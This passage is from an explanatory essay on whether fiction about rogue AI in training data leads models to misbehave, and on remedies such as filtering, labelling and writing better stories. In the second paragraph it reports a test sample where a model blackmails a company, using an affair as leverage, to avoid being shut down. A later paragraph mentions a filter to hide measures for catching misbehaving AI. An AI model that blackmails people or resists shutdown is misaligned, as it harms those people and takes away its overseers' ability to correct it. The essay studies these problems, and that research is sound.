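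Training on examples much closer to the tests was less effective. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. This suggests that what helped in Anthropic's stories may have been the explanations rather than the fiction.

Another possible cause of the blackmail is instrumental convergence. In a sample that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model's assigned goal is to serve American interests. It reasons that it can't do so once the company has shut it down, and that the affair gives it leverage. A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that instrumental convergence often explains why AIs behave badly, both in fiction and in reality. On this view, removing the novels from the training data would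 achieve little, since a capable enough system could work out the strategy for itself.

The sample can't show where the model's reasoning came from. The model could have worked out the argument from its goal, imitated a character who reasons that way, or reproduced an argument it had learned, since essays about instrumental convergence are also on the web.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by training four models: one on ordinary text, one on the same text without fiction about AI, one without safety research and one without either. If the model trained without the fiction misbehaved as much as the first, science fiction would be an unlikely cause. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the experiment would be expensive, but a large company could easily afford it. Sorting the text would be harder, because *AI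 2027* is both a story and a piece of safety research, and a forum post about *The Terminator* could belong in either category.

Critics of rogue-AI films should recognize that anyone who reads only the headline blaming dystopian science fiction will miss the human decision behind the blackmail. Anthropic's researchers traced the behavior mainly to a gap in the company's own training. Blaming novelists looks even less fair because, as IFLScience noted, Anthropic had agreed the year before to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors. They alleged that the company had used their works to train its models without permission or payment.

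### Filtering, labelling and better stories

Developers could remove stories and articles about AI villains before pretraining. Transformer reports that this works only if they catch roughly 90% of the troublesome text, and a thorough filter would also remove research that a model might need to recognize misbehaviour. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety group, proposes a narrower filter that would remove discussions of the security measures researchers use to catch a misbehaving AI. A model would then have to work out how to get round those measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. This filter would be worth using whether or not self-fulfilling misalignment is real.

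Developers could also keep the stories but mark text about harmful AI as "bad" during pretraining, then train the model to avoid producing that kind of text. The model might learn to recognize similar stories that nobody had marked, so the method wouldn't depend on finding them all.

Tice and colleagues favour adding good examples, which worked better than filtering in their experiments and could go into an existing training mix. The *AI 2027* team similarly suggested that a million stories about AIs cooperating with people might produce self-fulfilling *alignment*. One organization has received a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house".

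In his essay, Amodei suggests that science fiction about AI rebellion could give models expectations about their own behaviour that lead them to rebel. He takes this danger seriously but does not claim that anyone has proved it. It is one of several strange ways he thinks training might go wrong. A model might also conclude that it is playing a video game, or that killing people is justified because they eat animals. He suggests that a model could even pick up a desire for power as part of a personality learned from fiction, without reasoning about its goals. His remedy is the constitution, which he compares to the fictional role models whose virtues a child imitates.

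There is some evidence that documents like the constitution can influence what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents describing a different set of values, and then gave both the same further training. The models generalized from it differently.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that such effects can be very fragile. The researchers invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about a charter of fair rules. Later training used 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the later training with 164 of the examples changed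 to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it could still recite and endorse the charter about as well as before.

If 164 examples can undo the effect of that much training text, a developer shouldn't rely on stories about well-behaved AI. The result is also mildly reassuring about stories of rogue AI, since a small amount of later training might override them too. But the charter was an invented set of trading rules, and Baines and colleagues had to guess at company methods from public information. Stories about rebellious machines have been accumulating for a century and may be harder to override.

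Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, makes the most enthusiastic case for new fiction. He compares the training of language models to bad parenting in which toddlers hear about every terrible decision in history and only occasionally about something going right. He thinks models need stories about robots behaving well, and that removing bad examples from what he calls a model's "imagination diet" isn't enough.

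Finn treats it as settled that Claude acts like the AIs in the stories it has learned from, while Anthropic's researchers called this only most likely. He also names only famous villains, though most of the servant robots in the 2021 catalogue of popular films were loyal. His practical suggestion doesn't depend on either point, because good examples can help no matter what caused the bad behaviour. He accepts that nobody can write a story for every situation and hopes instead for something like a conscience, which he doesn't expect to be any easier to teach to machines than to people.

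Many of the new stories that helped in Anthropic's tests were about an AI having an ordinary, difficult conversation with a user, so the new stories don't need to be the old ones with a hero in place of the villain. Stories about such conversations have little commercial appeal, so developers will probably have to keep producing them.
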